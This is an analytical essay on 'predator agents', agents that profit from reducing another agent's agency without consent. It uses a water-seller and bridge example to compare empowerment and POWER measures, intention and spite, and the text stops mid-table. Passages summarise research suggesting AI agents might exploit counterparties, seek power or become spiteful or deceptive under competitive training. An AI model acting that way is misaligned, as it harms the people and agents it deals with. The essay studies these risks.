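# Predator agents: when one agent gains from reducing another's agency without consent

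## What a predator agent is

A predator agent is an agent that does better as another agent becomes less able to pursue its own goals, that can bring this loss about, and that acts without the other's agreement. The agents may be people, companies, states or computer programs. A shopkeeper who wrecks the road to a rival's shop fits the description, and so does a trading program that pushes another fund into a ruinous sale. The idea draws on economics, game theory, the philosophy of consent and research on artificial agents. None of these fields has a settled definition of the term, so it helps to state the conditions one by one. A is a predator agent with respect to B, its target, when:

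1. A's payoff rises as B's agency falls;
2. A can cause that fall;
3. A acts without B's consent.

A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent's goals. Agency is an agent's ability to use its own choices to bring about outcomes that serve its goals. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of agency, but this plain definition is enough to begin with. Disempowerment is a fall in agency relative to a baseline, which is either the agency the agent had before or the agency it would have had in other circumstances.

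### The bridge

Suppose A sells water in a village, and each unit costs A 1. B wants one unit, which is worth 10 to B. B can also cross a bridge for free and buy from C, who sells at cost, which is 4. If A charges more than 4, B will buy from C. So A charges 4 and earns 3 (assuming B buys from A when the two offers are equally good), and B gets something worth 10 for 4, a surplus of 6. That 6 is also the value of B's outside option, the best B can get by refusing A's deal.

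Suppose A can now spend 2 on one of two projects. The first is a filter that makes A's water worth 13 to B. B can still get a surplus of 6 from C, so A can raise the price only to 7. After paying for the water and the filter, A earns 4. The second project is to burn the bridge. B can then get water only from A, so A charges the full 10 and earns 7 after the same costs.

| A's project | Price | A earns | B's surplus | Total |
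|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Filter | 7 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Burn the bridge | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

C breaks even in every row. A burns the bridge, which leaves the village with a total surplus of 7 when it could have had 10. The filter creates 3 of new value for 2 of spending. Burning the bridge moves 6 from B to A and uses up 2 in the process, without creating any value.

Small changes to the story show what each condition rules out. If C's costs rise to 8 while the bridge stays intact, B's outside option shrinks to 2, and A can charge 8 and earn 7, as much as from arson. This isn't predation, because A did nothing to bring it about. If there had never been a bridge, A would charge 10 and B would get nothing. That may well be unfair, but A would not have taken any option away from B. Whether A counts as a predator in a case like that depends on the baseline, and someone who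 thinks B was entitled to a bridge will choose a different baseline.

A gains from burning the bridge only if it doesn't need B's consent. B would want at least 6 to give up the bridge willingly, but burning it earns A only 4 more than leaving it alone, so no payment would satisfy both. In chess, each capture also leaves the opponent with fewer moves and the capturing player better placed, but the winner isn't a predator because both players agreed to the rules. It is harder to say what counts as agreement when one side is desperate or deceived, and philosophers have competing theories.

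In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in each situation it might face. B's strategy here is to buy wherever the surplus is largest, and from A in a tie. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other players' strategies. A's best response to B's strategy is to burn the bridge and charge 10, and B's strategy is also a best response to A's. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others', the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, as the bottom row of the table shows.

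In a constant-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is a loss to the rest. Chess is an example, if a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. In a general-sum game the total can vary. The bridge is a general-sum game, with totals of 9, 10 and 7. Predation therefore doesn't require a fixed total, and in this case it reduces the total.

### Other meanings of "predatory"

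In biology, a predator kills and eats its prey, while a parasite usually leaves its host alive. The prey loses all its agency, but the predator benefits from the meal, and the lost agency is incidental. Biologists also describe animals that kill a competitor of another species and benefit both from eating it and from having one less competitor. This report is about the second kind of benefit, which comes from the other's loss of agency.

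Competition lawyers mostly use the word for pricing. A dominant firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market, then raises its prices. *Predatory pricing*, from Ireland's competition authority (CCPC), calls these two stages predation and recoupment. Officials from many countries compared their rules at a roundtable in 2004, and the proceedings, the OECD's *Predatory Foreclosure* (2005), record wide agreement that the law should protect competition rather than competitors. On that view, C's exclusion matters because of its effect on B. The officials agreed much less on how to recognise predation. Most jurisdictions at the time required a price below the firm's own costs, though they measured costs differently, and New Zealand and Korea could find predation even at prices above cost. Burning a bridge would count as what the OECD secretariat called "cheap exclusion"; its example was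 a firm lying to a regulator to hinder a rival. Such tactics cost far less than a price war and, unlike one, don't give customers a period of low prices first.

Finance has at least two of its own uses of the word "predatory". In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) apply it to trading that causes or exploits another investor's need to sell. In their model, a large fund is forced to sell its holdings. Other large traders know this and sell alongside it, which drives the price down further, and then buy back at the lower price. The fund raises less money than it would have in an orderly sale, and the traders keep the difference between their selling and buying prices. They can also start the process by pushing a solvent fund into distress. This result is theoretical, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe the real cases they cite, including the alleged trading against the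 hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, as anecdotal.

In "predatory lending," the target is the borrower. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 2004 that the phrase had no universally accepted definition and that people used it for a range of practices, including deception and fraud, that leave a borrower with unfavorable terms. The borrower signs a contract, so whether the lender is a predator agent depends on whether the signature amounts to consent.

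The meanings differ over whether the target is a meal, a rival, a fellow trader or a customer. The three conditions allow any of these, but they require the stronger party to gain by making the other weaker than it was. Both financial uses are looser and can cover an agent that merely finds a weakness and profits from it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses AI agents that deal with each other on behalf of different organisations, also covers this case. One failure it describes is an agent that spots a flaw in its counterparty and builds a bargaining strategy around it, which is easiest when the first agent is more capable or better informed. Under the three conditions this is exploitation rather than predation, though it can still do plenty of damage. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because even a trader who joins a sell-off that somebody else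 began reduces what the distressed fund can rescue.

### Incentive, act and disposition

A situation contains a predatory incentive whenever one agent would profit from disempowering another, whether or not anyone acts on it. In the village, A has this incentive whenever burning the bridge would cost A less than 6, the amount by which the fire raises the price. If A leaves the bridge standing anyway, A has the incentive but is not a predator.

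A predatory act is an action that pays because it reduces another's agency without consent. The gain must depend on that reduction. If B had a boat and could still reach C at no extra cost, the fire would earn A nothing and waste 2. The filter pays even with the bridge standing. Many actions harm a competitor as a by-product, as better water would if C had been making a living by selling to B.

Conduct alone often can't show whether an action is predatory. The discussion paper *The economics of predation* models an industry in which firms' costs fall as they gain experience. Such a firm has a good reason to price low early on, since each sale helps it lower its costs, but the same low price may also drive a rival out. Behaviour that looks like predation arises routinely in the model, often alongside other equilibria with much less aggressive pricing. The economists had to break the pricing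 incentive into parts to distinguish predation from competition to become more efficient.

Predation doesn't require a disposition, meaning a tendency such as spite or a taste for dominance that an agent carries from one situation to the next. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a simulation of two pendulums joined by a tendon. A separate agent controls each pendulum and tries to maximise its own empowerment, roughly the influence its actions have over its own future position. Neither agent's objective refers to the other. When one had a much stronger motor, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while its pull on the tendon held the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength could reach the upright position together, though each had less empowerment than in the most lopsided cases. So an agent with no interest in harming anyone can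 disempower its neighbour. The experiment is weaker evidence of predation, because the restraint on the weaker pendulum may be a side effect of the stronger one's balancing and not the source of its gain. Agents of this kind also don't always conflict. An earlier survey, *Empowerment* (2013), found that when two agents each pursue their own empowerment, the outcome depends heavily on the scenario, and only some scenarios resemble a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss.

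The line between situation and disposition is less clear when an agent cares about its rank. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) sets out a mathematical model in which agents want power in absolute terms and also want more of it than others have. A single parameter in their utility sets the balance. Destructive action becomes attractive as the parameter shifts towards relative power, and cooperation becomes attractive as it shifts towards absolute growth. The model also assumes that a unit of power spent on harming another agent removes more than the same unit spent on helping would add. Given those assumptions, it is unsurprising that destruction can benefit an agent. But the model also shows a second reason to want another agent weak. In the village, A gains from B's weakness because B's poor outside option holds down the price, whereas an agent that values being ahead gains from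 B's weakness directly, even if the two never trade.

### Where predation falls among multi-agent failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures between AI agents by what the agents want and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective fail to work together. For example, two cars trained on different countries' traffic rules might both try to clear the way for an ambulance and end up blocking it. Conflict happens when agents whose objectives partly differ fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want, such as sellers fixing prices. The scheme leaves out constant-sum games in which cooperation would be desirable, because the players in those games have no joint gain to miss.

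Predation has no entry of its own in this scheme. Miscoordination can't contain it: if A and B want exactly the same outcomes, A has no gain that B doesn't share. Most predation belongs under conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly as any outcome, among agents with mixed motives, that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. An outcome lies on that frontier when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The burned bridge fails the test. Had A left it standing and B paid 8.5 for the water, A would have earned 7.5 instead of 7, and B would have kept 1.5 instead of nothing. They don't get there because B, with the bridge still up, has no reason to pay more than 4, and A has no way to hold B to a promise. (A promise made to stop somebody from burning your bridge is also not far from extortion, which appears in the report as a form of conflict in its own right.)

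Predation isn't always conflict by this definition, though, because the definition tests for wasted value and predation can be a pure transfer. Suppose A lost nothing by burning and there were no filter. A would earn 9 and B nothing, the same total as before. No rearrangement could help B without making A worse off, so the outcome is on the frontier. It therefore isn't conflict, even though A has removed B's only alternative.

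Predation can also work through collusion. A could leave the bridge alone and pay C a small sum to stop serving B. C earns nothing from selling at cost, so C would gladly accept. Both sellers consent, and the deal disempowers B as much as burning the bridge would.

Making agents more loyal to their users would not remove the problem. A software agent that served only A, and did so perfectly, would burn the bridge. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each AI agent with its own user does not prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge. They also warn of "agentic inequality", in which people with stronger or more numerous agents use them to out-negotiate or exploit people with weaker ones.

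Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures as a risk factor, a condition that makes the failures more likely. These pressures determine which behaviours survive, first through training and later through developers' and users' choices about which systems to keep. If selection favours whichever system does best relative to the others, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, and training creates the same incentive that the single bridge created in the village. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that such competition could make AI systems aggressive, deceptive or spiteful, much as evolution may have done to humans. When they wrote in early 2025, research had largely left open whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

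## How an agent's agency can be measured

Showing that A has disempowered B requires a measure of B's agency, and researchers have proposed several. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes. POWER (capitalized to mark the technical term) measures how well an agent could do across a range of goals. Both fall when the bridge burns, but in other cases one can rise while the other falls sharply.

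### Empowerment

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as signals that the agent sends to its own future. If B's actions make no difference to what B later observes, no signal gets through. Information theory gives the amount that does get through in bits. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone has observed it:

> H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Now let U be the agent's action and S′ what the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation:

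> I(U; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | U)

The last term is the uncertainty about S′ that remains once the action is known. An agent's empowerment in a state s is the largest mutual information it could achieve there by choosing the probabilities p(u) of its actions:

> Empowerment(s) = max over p(u) of I(U; S′ | s)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. *Empowerment* shows that when every action has one certain outcome, this capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. B can end the day having bought from A, bought from C or bought nothing, and these three outcomes give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. After the fire, only two outcomes remain, which give 1 bit.

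This result depends on which outcomes count as distinguishable. If B observes only whether it has water, there are two outcomes both before and after the fire, so B's empowerment stays at 1 bit.

The maximum in the formula also matters. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same place and one leads somewhere else. If the agent picks among them evenly, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits (the paper gives roughly 0.05 in natural-log units). But the agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

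Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this maximum "potential" empowerment. They distinguish it from "effective" empowerment, the mutual information an agent achieves under its actual policy (its rule for choosing actions). In their version, the agent chooses among whole patterns of behaviour, called skills, instead of single actions. They compare a hiker who stays on a peak, with every trail available, to one who uses the trails. Effective empowerment can't exceed potential empowerment, so *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar quantity as a lower-bound estimate. It notes that empowerment itself depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, not on the policy.

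The difference matters for predation. B always buys from A, so the outcome is certain and B's effective empowerment is 0 bits both before and after the fire. Someone who studied only B's shopping habits would find no loss of control. B never used the bridge, but the fire still took away its outside option.

### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look. If crossing the river takes two hours and the calculation covers one, the fire changes nothing. They define POWER as follows:

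> POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ, R) − R(s) ]

The symbols mean:

- s is the agent's current state.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for one goal the agent might have.
- E is an average over many such goals, weighted by a probability distribution that the analyst chooses.
- γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its full value.
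- V is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent could expect from s if it pursued R perfectly.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose the analyst knows nothing about the agent's goals and draws a reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to settle in has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and one that can choose among three has 3/4. On these assumptions, the fire lowers B's POWER only from 3/4 to 2/3. If the analyst instead knows that B wants only water, there is just one goal to average over. If the day is also treated as a single step, B's POWER is the best surplus it can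 get, which falls from 6 to 0.

Measuring agency against a single goal can also miss a loss. Suppose B has a cousin across the river. B wants water on half of all days and wants to visit the cousin, which is worth 8, on the other half. With the bridge standing, B's average is (6 + 8)/2 = 7. A now burns the bridge but, fearing the neighbours' anger, keeps the price of water at 4. B has lost nothing if we measure only the water goal, but its average over both goals has fallen from 7 to 3. If B wanted to visit on only one day in ten, the average would fall from 6.2 to 5.4, so the measured loss depends on the goals' weights as well as on which goals are included. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution over goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to sit in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

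So far A's price has been part of the scenery, although A sets it. In a 2021 post written under Turner's mentorship, Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends the measure to Bayesian games. In such a game each player has a private type, which here is its goal, and all players know the probabilities of the different types. The definition takes two steps:

> fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) = E[ rᵢ(tᵢ, a) ]
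>
> POWERᵢ(σ) = E[ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

Player i has type tᵢ and takes action aᵢ, while a lists the actions of all players and rᵢ is player i's reward. The symbol σ lists everyone's strategies, and σ₋ᵢ lists everyone's except i's. The first average runs over what i doesn't know about the others, namely their types and any random choices they make. The second runs over the goals i might have. POWER is therefore the best that i could do, on average over its goals, if everybody else kept to their strategies. (The post also proves a result about total POWER in constant-sum games, which bears on when one agent's gain must be another's loss.)

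In the village, A's strategy is to charge 4 while the bridge stands and 10 once it has gone. Given that strategy, the fire takes B from 6 to 0, counting only water. An analyst who assumed that A would keep charging 4 would report no loss. One commenter on the post pointed out that the definition requires knowing what the other players will actually do, which can itself be a hard problem.

### Power over others

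The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In 1962 the economist John Harsanyi extended this account to include what A gives up to exert the influence and what B would lose by refusing.

A demand for a price of 7 shows what the costs add. While the bridge stands, B can refuse and pay C only 4, which saves B 3. After the fire, the same demand is much harder to refuse, because B would go without water and lose the surplus of 3 it would have had at that price.

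Power over others is distinct from the ability to reach one's own goals. A hermit with a good well can reach his goals without power over anyone, while a bully may push people around and gain nothing from it. The definition of a predator agent needs both ideas, because A must have power over B and use it to reduce B's ability to reach B's goals.

Stavrianos began measuring this kind of influence in a second post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, which is labeled unreviewed. IMPACT measures how much a player's choice changes the expected value of an outcome, such as another player's reward.

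### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the measures to several changes in the village. The first POWER column assumes no knowledge of B's goals, as in the even draws above. The second assumes that B wants only water, so it shows B's attainable surplus.

| Change | Empowerment (bits) | POWER, goals unknown | POWER, water only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 0.75 | 6 |
| A burns the bridge | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
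| Three useless stalls open | 2.58 | 0.86 | 6 |
| A burns the bridge and opens the stalls | 2.32 | 0.83 | 0 |
| The bridge drops B in the river half the time | 1.58 | 0.73 | 3 |
| A replaces the bridge with a ferry and always rows | 1.58 | 0.75 | 6 |
| A replaces the bridge with a ferry and never rows | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A changes B's taste in water | 1.58 | 0.75 | 6 |

Adding useless options is the easiest way to inflate a measure that ignores goals. Three stalls selling things B doesn't want raise B's empowerment by a full bit without increasing its surplus. An arsonist who opened the stalls on the day of the fire could claim to have empowered B and cite POWER with unknown goals as evidence. Only the last column shows that B ended up worse off.

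Ji and colleagues prove a limited link between empowerment and reward. They consider an agent that has learned a set of skills and then picks the best one for a randomly drawn goal. If the world has finitely many states and the distribution of goals favours none of them, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and later states (in natural-log units). The guarantee fails when some states matter more than others, and empowerment can then be arbitrarily large while the agent gains almost nothing from it. In continuous worlds, an agent may also have any number of distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same place. If B could choose among a thousand spots on its own bank, it would have about 10 bits of empowerment but still could not reach C.

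Empowerment doesn't capture the loss B suffers when the bridge is rotten. Half the time B reaches C, and half the time it ends up in the river, too late to buy from anybody. If B doesn't mind getting wet and judges crossing by its average payoff, crossing is worth 3, so A can raise its price to 7. Yet B's empowerment is unchanged, because one can still tell from where B ends up, even if that is the river, which action it took. If a failed crossing simply left B at home, empowerment would drop to 1.17 bits. The measure depends on whether outcomes can be told apart, regardless of whether B succeeds. Ji and colleagues give a related example, in which an agent with two reliable destinations has more empowerment than one with three unreliable ones, although the second agent can expect more reward on average.

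The ferry leaves C's shop reachable, but only if A rows. A map of the village would show the same destinations as before. Whether B has lost anything depends on the strategy one assumes for A. If A always agrees to row, B does as well as with a bridge, but if A refuses, B does as badly as after a fire. B depends on A in both cases, and none of the columns shows this while A is still rowing. The best result B can secure when A does its worst does show it, since that is 6 with a bridge A can't damage and 0 with the ferry. Turner considered defining multi-agent POWER as what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts and decided it wasn't quite right, but it works well as a measure of dependence.

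A coin game in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* illustrates a similar point about groups. Each player chooses heads or tails, and all of them win if the number of heads is odd. Players who coordinate can win every time. But when the others choose at random, a player wins equally often with heads or tails, so no single player has any control over whether the group wins.

The last row is the hardest case. Suppose A leaves the bridge alone and uses flattery and clever advertising until B values A's water at 16, though the water hasn't changed. C's water is still worth 10 to B. A can now charge 10, and its profit rises from 3 to 9. By B's new tastes, B still gets a surplus of 6. By its old tastes, B pays 10 for water worth 10 and gets no surplus, though it could still walk to C and get 6. B's options are intact, and none of the measures in the table change. If A has done something wrong,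 the wrong is in how it changed B's wants, and measuring what B can attain won't reveal it.

A lie is easier to deal with. If A falsely tells B that the bridge has collapsed, B's options and wants are unchanged, but B won't try to cross and A can charge 10. Turner and colleagues offer a version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which assumes that an agent pursues each goal with the best policy it knows about, instead of perfectly. They give the example of a lottery, where some policy would have you pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. This version correctly lowers B's POWER from 6 to 0.

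### When many agents act at once

Each agent's empowerment depends on what its neighbours do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the source of the linked pendulums in the previous section, models this as an interference channel, a telecommunications concept in which several senders transmit at once, each to its own receiver, and each receiver also picks up the other senders' transmissions. In the model, an agent's actions are its signal, its own future state is the receiver, and other agents' actions are noise.

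In the simplest case, where each agent controls one quantity such as an angle, an agent's empowerment is:

> ½ log₂ (1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference))

Signal is the variation in an agent's later state that its own actions can produce with a fixed amount of effort. Interference is the variation that other agents' actions produce in that same state. If the signal is 3 and the sensor noise is 1, an agent without interference has 1 bit of agency. A neighbour whose actions add interference of 2 cuts this to half a bit. The full model replaces these numbers with matrices to cover agents that control several quantities over many time steps.

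The calculation first estimates how sensitive each agent's later state is to every agent's actions. Then, one at a time, the agents spread their effort over the kinds of action that have the most effect relative to the noise. Each agent's choice changes the noise for the others, who adjust, and the process repeats until the agents' plans form a Nash equilibrium. Because the calculation includes every pair of agents, the computation per round grows with the square of the number of agents. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, however, pairs in the second-nearest distance band influenced each other only about 1/700 as strongly as the nearest pairs, so the calculation could leave out most pairs.

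This method estimates how much control each agent has and which neighbours reduce it. It can also estimate how much control an agent would recover without a neighbour's interference. But it is limited for studying predation because it approximates the effects of actions as small and proportional, close to the path the system would follow if nobody acted, whereas burning a bridge has a large, irreversible effect. The method also treats other agents as noise, although A's price is a predictable response to B's lack of alternatives. It measures empowerment, so it doesn't account for what any agent wants.

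The flock shows why the last limit matters. Each agent tends to turn the way its neighbours are heading, and its empowerment is its control over its own heading. When the agents just followed this tendency, they lined up and their average empowerment fell steadily. No agent was trying to gain from that loss, and an agent that wanted to travel with the others would have got what it wanted. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents kept more control. Influence from a neighbour can also help, as in the pendulum experiment, where an agent that worked to raise its partner's empowerment got the partner upright in cases where the partner could not have managed alone.

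### Choosing a measure

When B's goals are known, POWER over those goals is the natural measure of how much agency B lost through A's act. The analyst should let A respond as it really would, since most of the damage in the village came from the new price. When the goals are uncertain, the analyst can try several distributions and check whether B still loses POWER. Turner has since added a warning to his copy of Stavrianos's post that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception about how AI systems work, so the reward used to train a system is a poor guide to which goals belong in the distribution.

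Empowerment can be measured without a list of goals, so it is useful for studying an unfamiliar agent or taking a first look at a system with many agents. A fall in empowerment is a reason to look closer, though an agent whose empowerment rises is not necessarily better off. Records of behaviour usually give only effective empowerment, a lower bound that may leave out the unused options a predator would want to destroy. Estimating the rest from logs is a problem for detection.

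When the concern is B's dependence on A, the worst-case figure for B's agency is the one to calculate, even while A is behaving well. Comparing the same measure of B's agency with and without A's act shows whether A caused a loss. If A may have changed what B wants, it is best to report the result under both B's old goals and its new ones, because choosing between them is a question about consent.

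## When one agent gains from another's loss of agency

A predator agent's payoff rises as its target's agency falls. To make this exact, let b be a measure of B's agency, and let V(b) be the highest payoff A can reach when B's agency is b and A's own abilities stay the same. A gains from lowering B's agency from b′ to b if:

> V(b) > V(b′), where b < b′

In the village, b is the surplus B can get by crossing the bridge to C. A charges 10 − b, the highest price B will accept, and the water costs A 1. Before the cost of any project, A's best payoff is therefore:

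> V(b) = 9 − b

The slope of this line is −1, so each unit of surplus that B can get elsewhere reduces A's profit by one unit. While the bridge stands, b is 6 and A earns 3. After A burns it, b is 0 and A earns 9, or 7 after subtracting the 2 it spent on burning the bridge.

This comparison has to hold A's own abilities fixed because many actions change both A's abilities and B's agency. The filter turns the line into 12 − b, which raises A's profit by 3 at every level of B's agency, whereas the fire moves A along its existing line. Theft is harder to classify. If A steals B's fishing boat, A is better off and B has fewer options, but A may have gained only from having a boat. We can check by imagining that A already owned an equally good one. If A would then gain nothing from B's loss, A's gain came from having the boat, and B's loss of agency was incidental.

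V is the best payoff A could reach, so A's actual earnings can be a poor measure of V. If a flood destroys the bridge and A keeps charging 4 out of decency, A still earns 3 even though V has risen to 9.

Small changes in B's agency can also be misleading. If C charged only 0.5 for water, B's outside option would be worth 9.5 and A couldn't sell to B at a profit. A toll of 0.3 on the bridge wouldn't help A, since B would still get 9.2 from C, but burning the bridge would raise A's profit from 0 to 9. Someone who tested only small tolls would conclude that A had nothing to gain from weakening B.

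### When A wants B weak in one way and strong in another

A needs B to have no other seller, but it also needs B to have money. The sign of the slope can therefore differ between parts of B's agency. Employment shows this more clearly. Suppose A hires B to carry water, B's work is worth q to A, and B could earn a wage of w from C. A has to match that wage, so its best payoff is:

> V(q, w) = q − w

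A gains when B becomes more productive and loses when B's other job offers improve. If B's output q is 12 and its outside wage w is 5, A keeps 7. A free training course that raised B's output by 3 and its outside wage by 4 would leave A with 6, so A would rather B didn't take it. If the course raised the outside wage by only 1, A would keep 9 and would want B to take it. A would gain most by training B and also stopping C from hiring it. B would then produce 15, and A could keep nearly all of it because B would have no other job to go to (coerced labour is the extreme case).

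A single score for B's agency could hide this, because it might not change when B has more skill but less freedom to leave. The slope has to be worked out separately for each ability A could affect.

In a team task, the slope can be positive throughout. Suppose A and B fish from a heavy boat that needs two rowers, and each gets a number of fish equal to the product of their strengths. If A's strength is 3, A loses 3 fish for every unit of strength B loses. A might still gain by taking a choice away from B, for example by locking a hatch B keeps opening by mistake. But B gains too, and the best result B could reach hasn't changed, so B's POWER is no lower.

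### End, means and side effect

A might burn the bridge because it wants B to suffer, because it wants a higher price, or because it wants charcoal. The table shows what A gains in each case after paying 2 for the fire. B loses its surplus of 6 in every row. The right-hand column shows what A would gain if B had a boat and could still reach C at no extra cost.

| Situation | A's gain | A's gain if B has a boat |
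|---|---|---|
| A's shop is closed, and each unit B loses is worth ½ to A | 1 | −2 |
| A's shop is open, and A can raise its price | 4 | −2 |
| A's shop is closed, and A sells the charcoal for 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A's shop is open, and A sells the charcoal for 3 | 7 | 1 |

In the top row, B's loss is an end in itself for A. In the second row, it is a means to a higher price. In both cases, A would leave the bridge alone if B had a boat. Closing A's shop would tell the two cases apart, because A would still burn the bridge if it wanted B to suffer but not if it only wanted profit. In the third row, B's loss is a side effect, since A would light the same fire even if it did B no harm.

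Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a similar question to define intention formally in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even though he knows he will.

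The definition gives the expected answers for the first three rows of the table. The fourth is less clear because 6 of the 7 that A gains comes from B's loss, but A would burn the bridge even if B had a boat, which makes that loss look like a side effect. For agents with several reasons, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make another action just as good. The higher price alone is worth 6 to A and the charcoal alone is worth 3, both less than the 7 that A gets from the fire. Together they are worth 9, so A intends both.

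The boat question and this definition give different answers because they measure different things. The boat question tests whether taking away A's gain from B's weakness would have saved the bridge. It wouldn't have, but A still had a reason to want B weak, which is what the definition measures. That reason affects what A does next. If B then bought a boat, A would give up as much as 6 to sink it.

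Ward and colleagues also give a test based on a causal diagram. An agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects that outcome and the outcome affects its payoff. They prove that this is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive, an existing concept for when an agent would benefit from controlling something as a means to its goal. When the shop is closed and only charcoal is at stake, the fire affects B's options, but B's options don't affect A's payoff, so the slope of V is zero. Opening the shop makes A's payoff depend on B's options.

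The paper's main definition of intention uses the world as the agent believes it to be. If A doesn't know that B uses the bridge, the charcoal fire may let A charge more later without A having intended it. B is just as thirsty whether or not A intended this, so a definition of intention doesn't measure how much harm an act does.

### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. A spiteful agent may want to harm everybody, only those it thinks have wronged it, or only members of a particular group. Punishment isn't necessarily spiteful, since an agent may punish only to discourage the same behaviour in future.

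A simple way to model spite is to let A's utility include B's surplus with a weight k:

> A's utility = A's profit + k × B's surplus

A is indifferent to B if k is 0, cares about B to some extent if k is positive, and is spiteful if k is negative. With its shop open, A's best attainable utility is 9 − (1 − k)b. The fire cuts b from 6 to 0, which raises A's utility by 6(1 − k), before subtracting whatever A loses by setting it. If setting the fire lowers A's utility by 8, a self-interested A (k = 0) would not do it, because it gains only 6, but an A with k = −½ would, because it gains 9.

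Spite can therefore make A willing to lose money to hurt B, and a reputation for spite can earn A money. Suppose the fire costs 8 and A threatens to burn the bridge unless B pays 7 for water. If A is known to be self-interested, B can ignore the threat, since A would earn 1 after a fire and 3 without one. If A is known to have k = −½, B should take the threat seriously, because A's utility is 1 with the fire and 0 without it. B does better to pay 7 and keep a surplus of 3, so A earns 6 instead of 3 without burning the bridge.

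Macé and colleagues describe four ways that spite could arise in AI systems. Training could favour it because other agents give in to an agent that seems willing to bear the costs of a fight, or because the training scheme rewards whoever finishes ahead. A system could also imitate spiteful people, or carry a habit of punishing over into situations where it serves no purpose. Their comparison with humans suggests that some forms of spite are more likely than others. They describe a general wish to impose large costs on others as rare in people, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers as ubiquitous. They also cite a review which found that people sometimes take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. They present the four mechanisms as possibilities, and none of this is evidence that current AI systems are spiteful.

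If A and B both have k = −1, each cares only about how far ahead of the other it is. If A gets x and B gets y, A's utility is x − y and B's is y − x. These add up to zero whatever x and y are, so A and B are playing a constant-sum game.

### The constant-sum theorem

Away from such games, A may be able to gain without B losing anything. Stavrianos worked out with Turner how far that remains possible inside them. Suppose the players' rewards add up to c whatever goals they have and whatever they do. Then for any list of strategies σ:

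> POWER₁(σ) + … + POWERₙ(σ) ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. As before, a player's POWER is the best it could do, on average over its possible goals, if the others kept to their strategies. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a player i with some goal. Its best action earns at least as much as its actual strategy does, since a maximum can't be lower than an average.
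2. Average this over all the goals i might have. The best actions now give POWERᵢ(σ), and the actual strategy gives i's expected reward, so POWERᵢ(σ) is at least as large as i's expected reward.
3. Add up the players. Their rewards total c in every outcome, so their expected rewards total c as well. Their POWER therefore totals at least c.
4. The total equals c only if no player could do better for any goal it might have. That is what it means for σ to be a Nash equilibrium in a game of this kind.

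The proof also shows that any excess over c is the sum of what each player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs.

Matching pennies is the standard small example. A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins 1 if the sides match and B wins 1 if they differ, so c is 1.

| A shows | B shows | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
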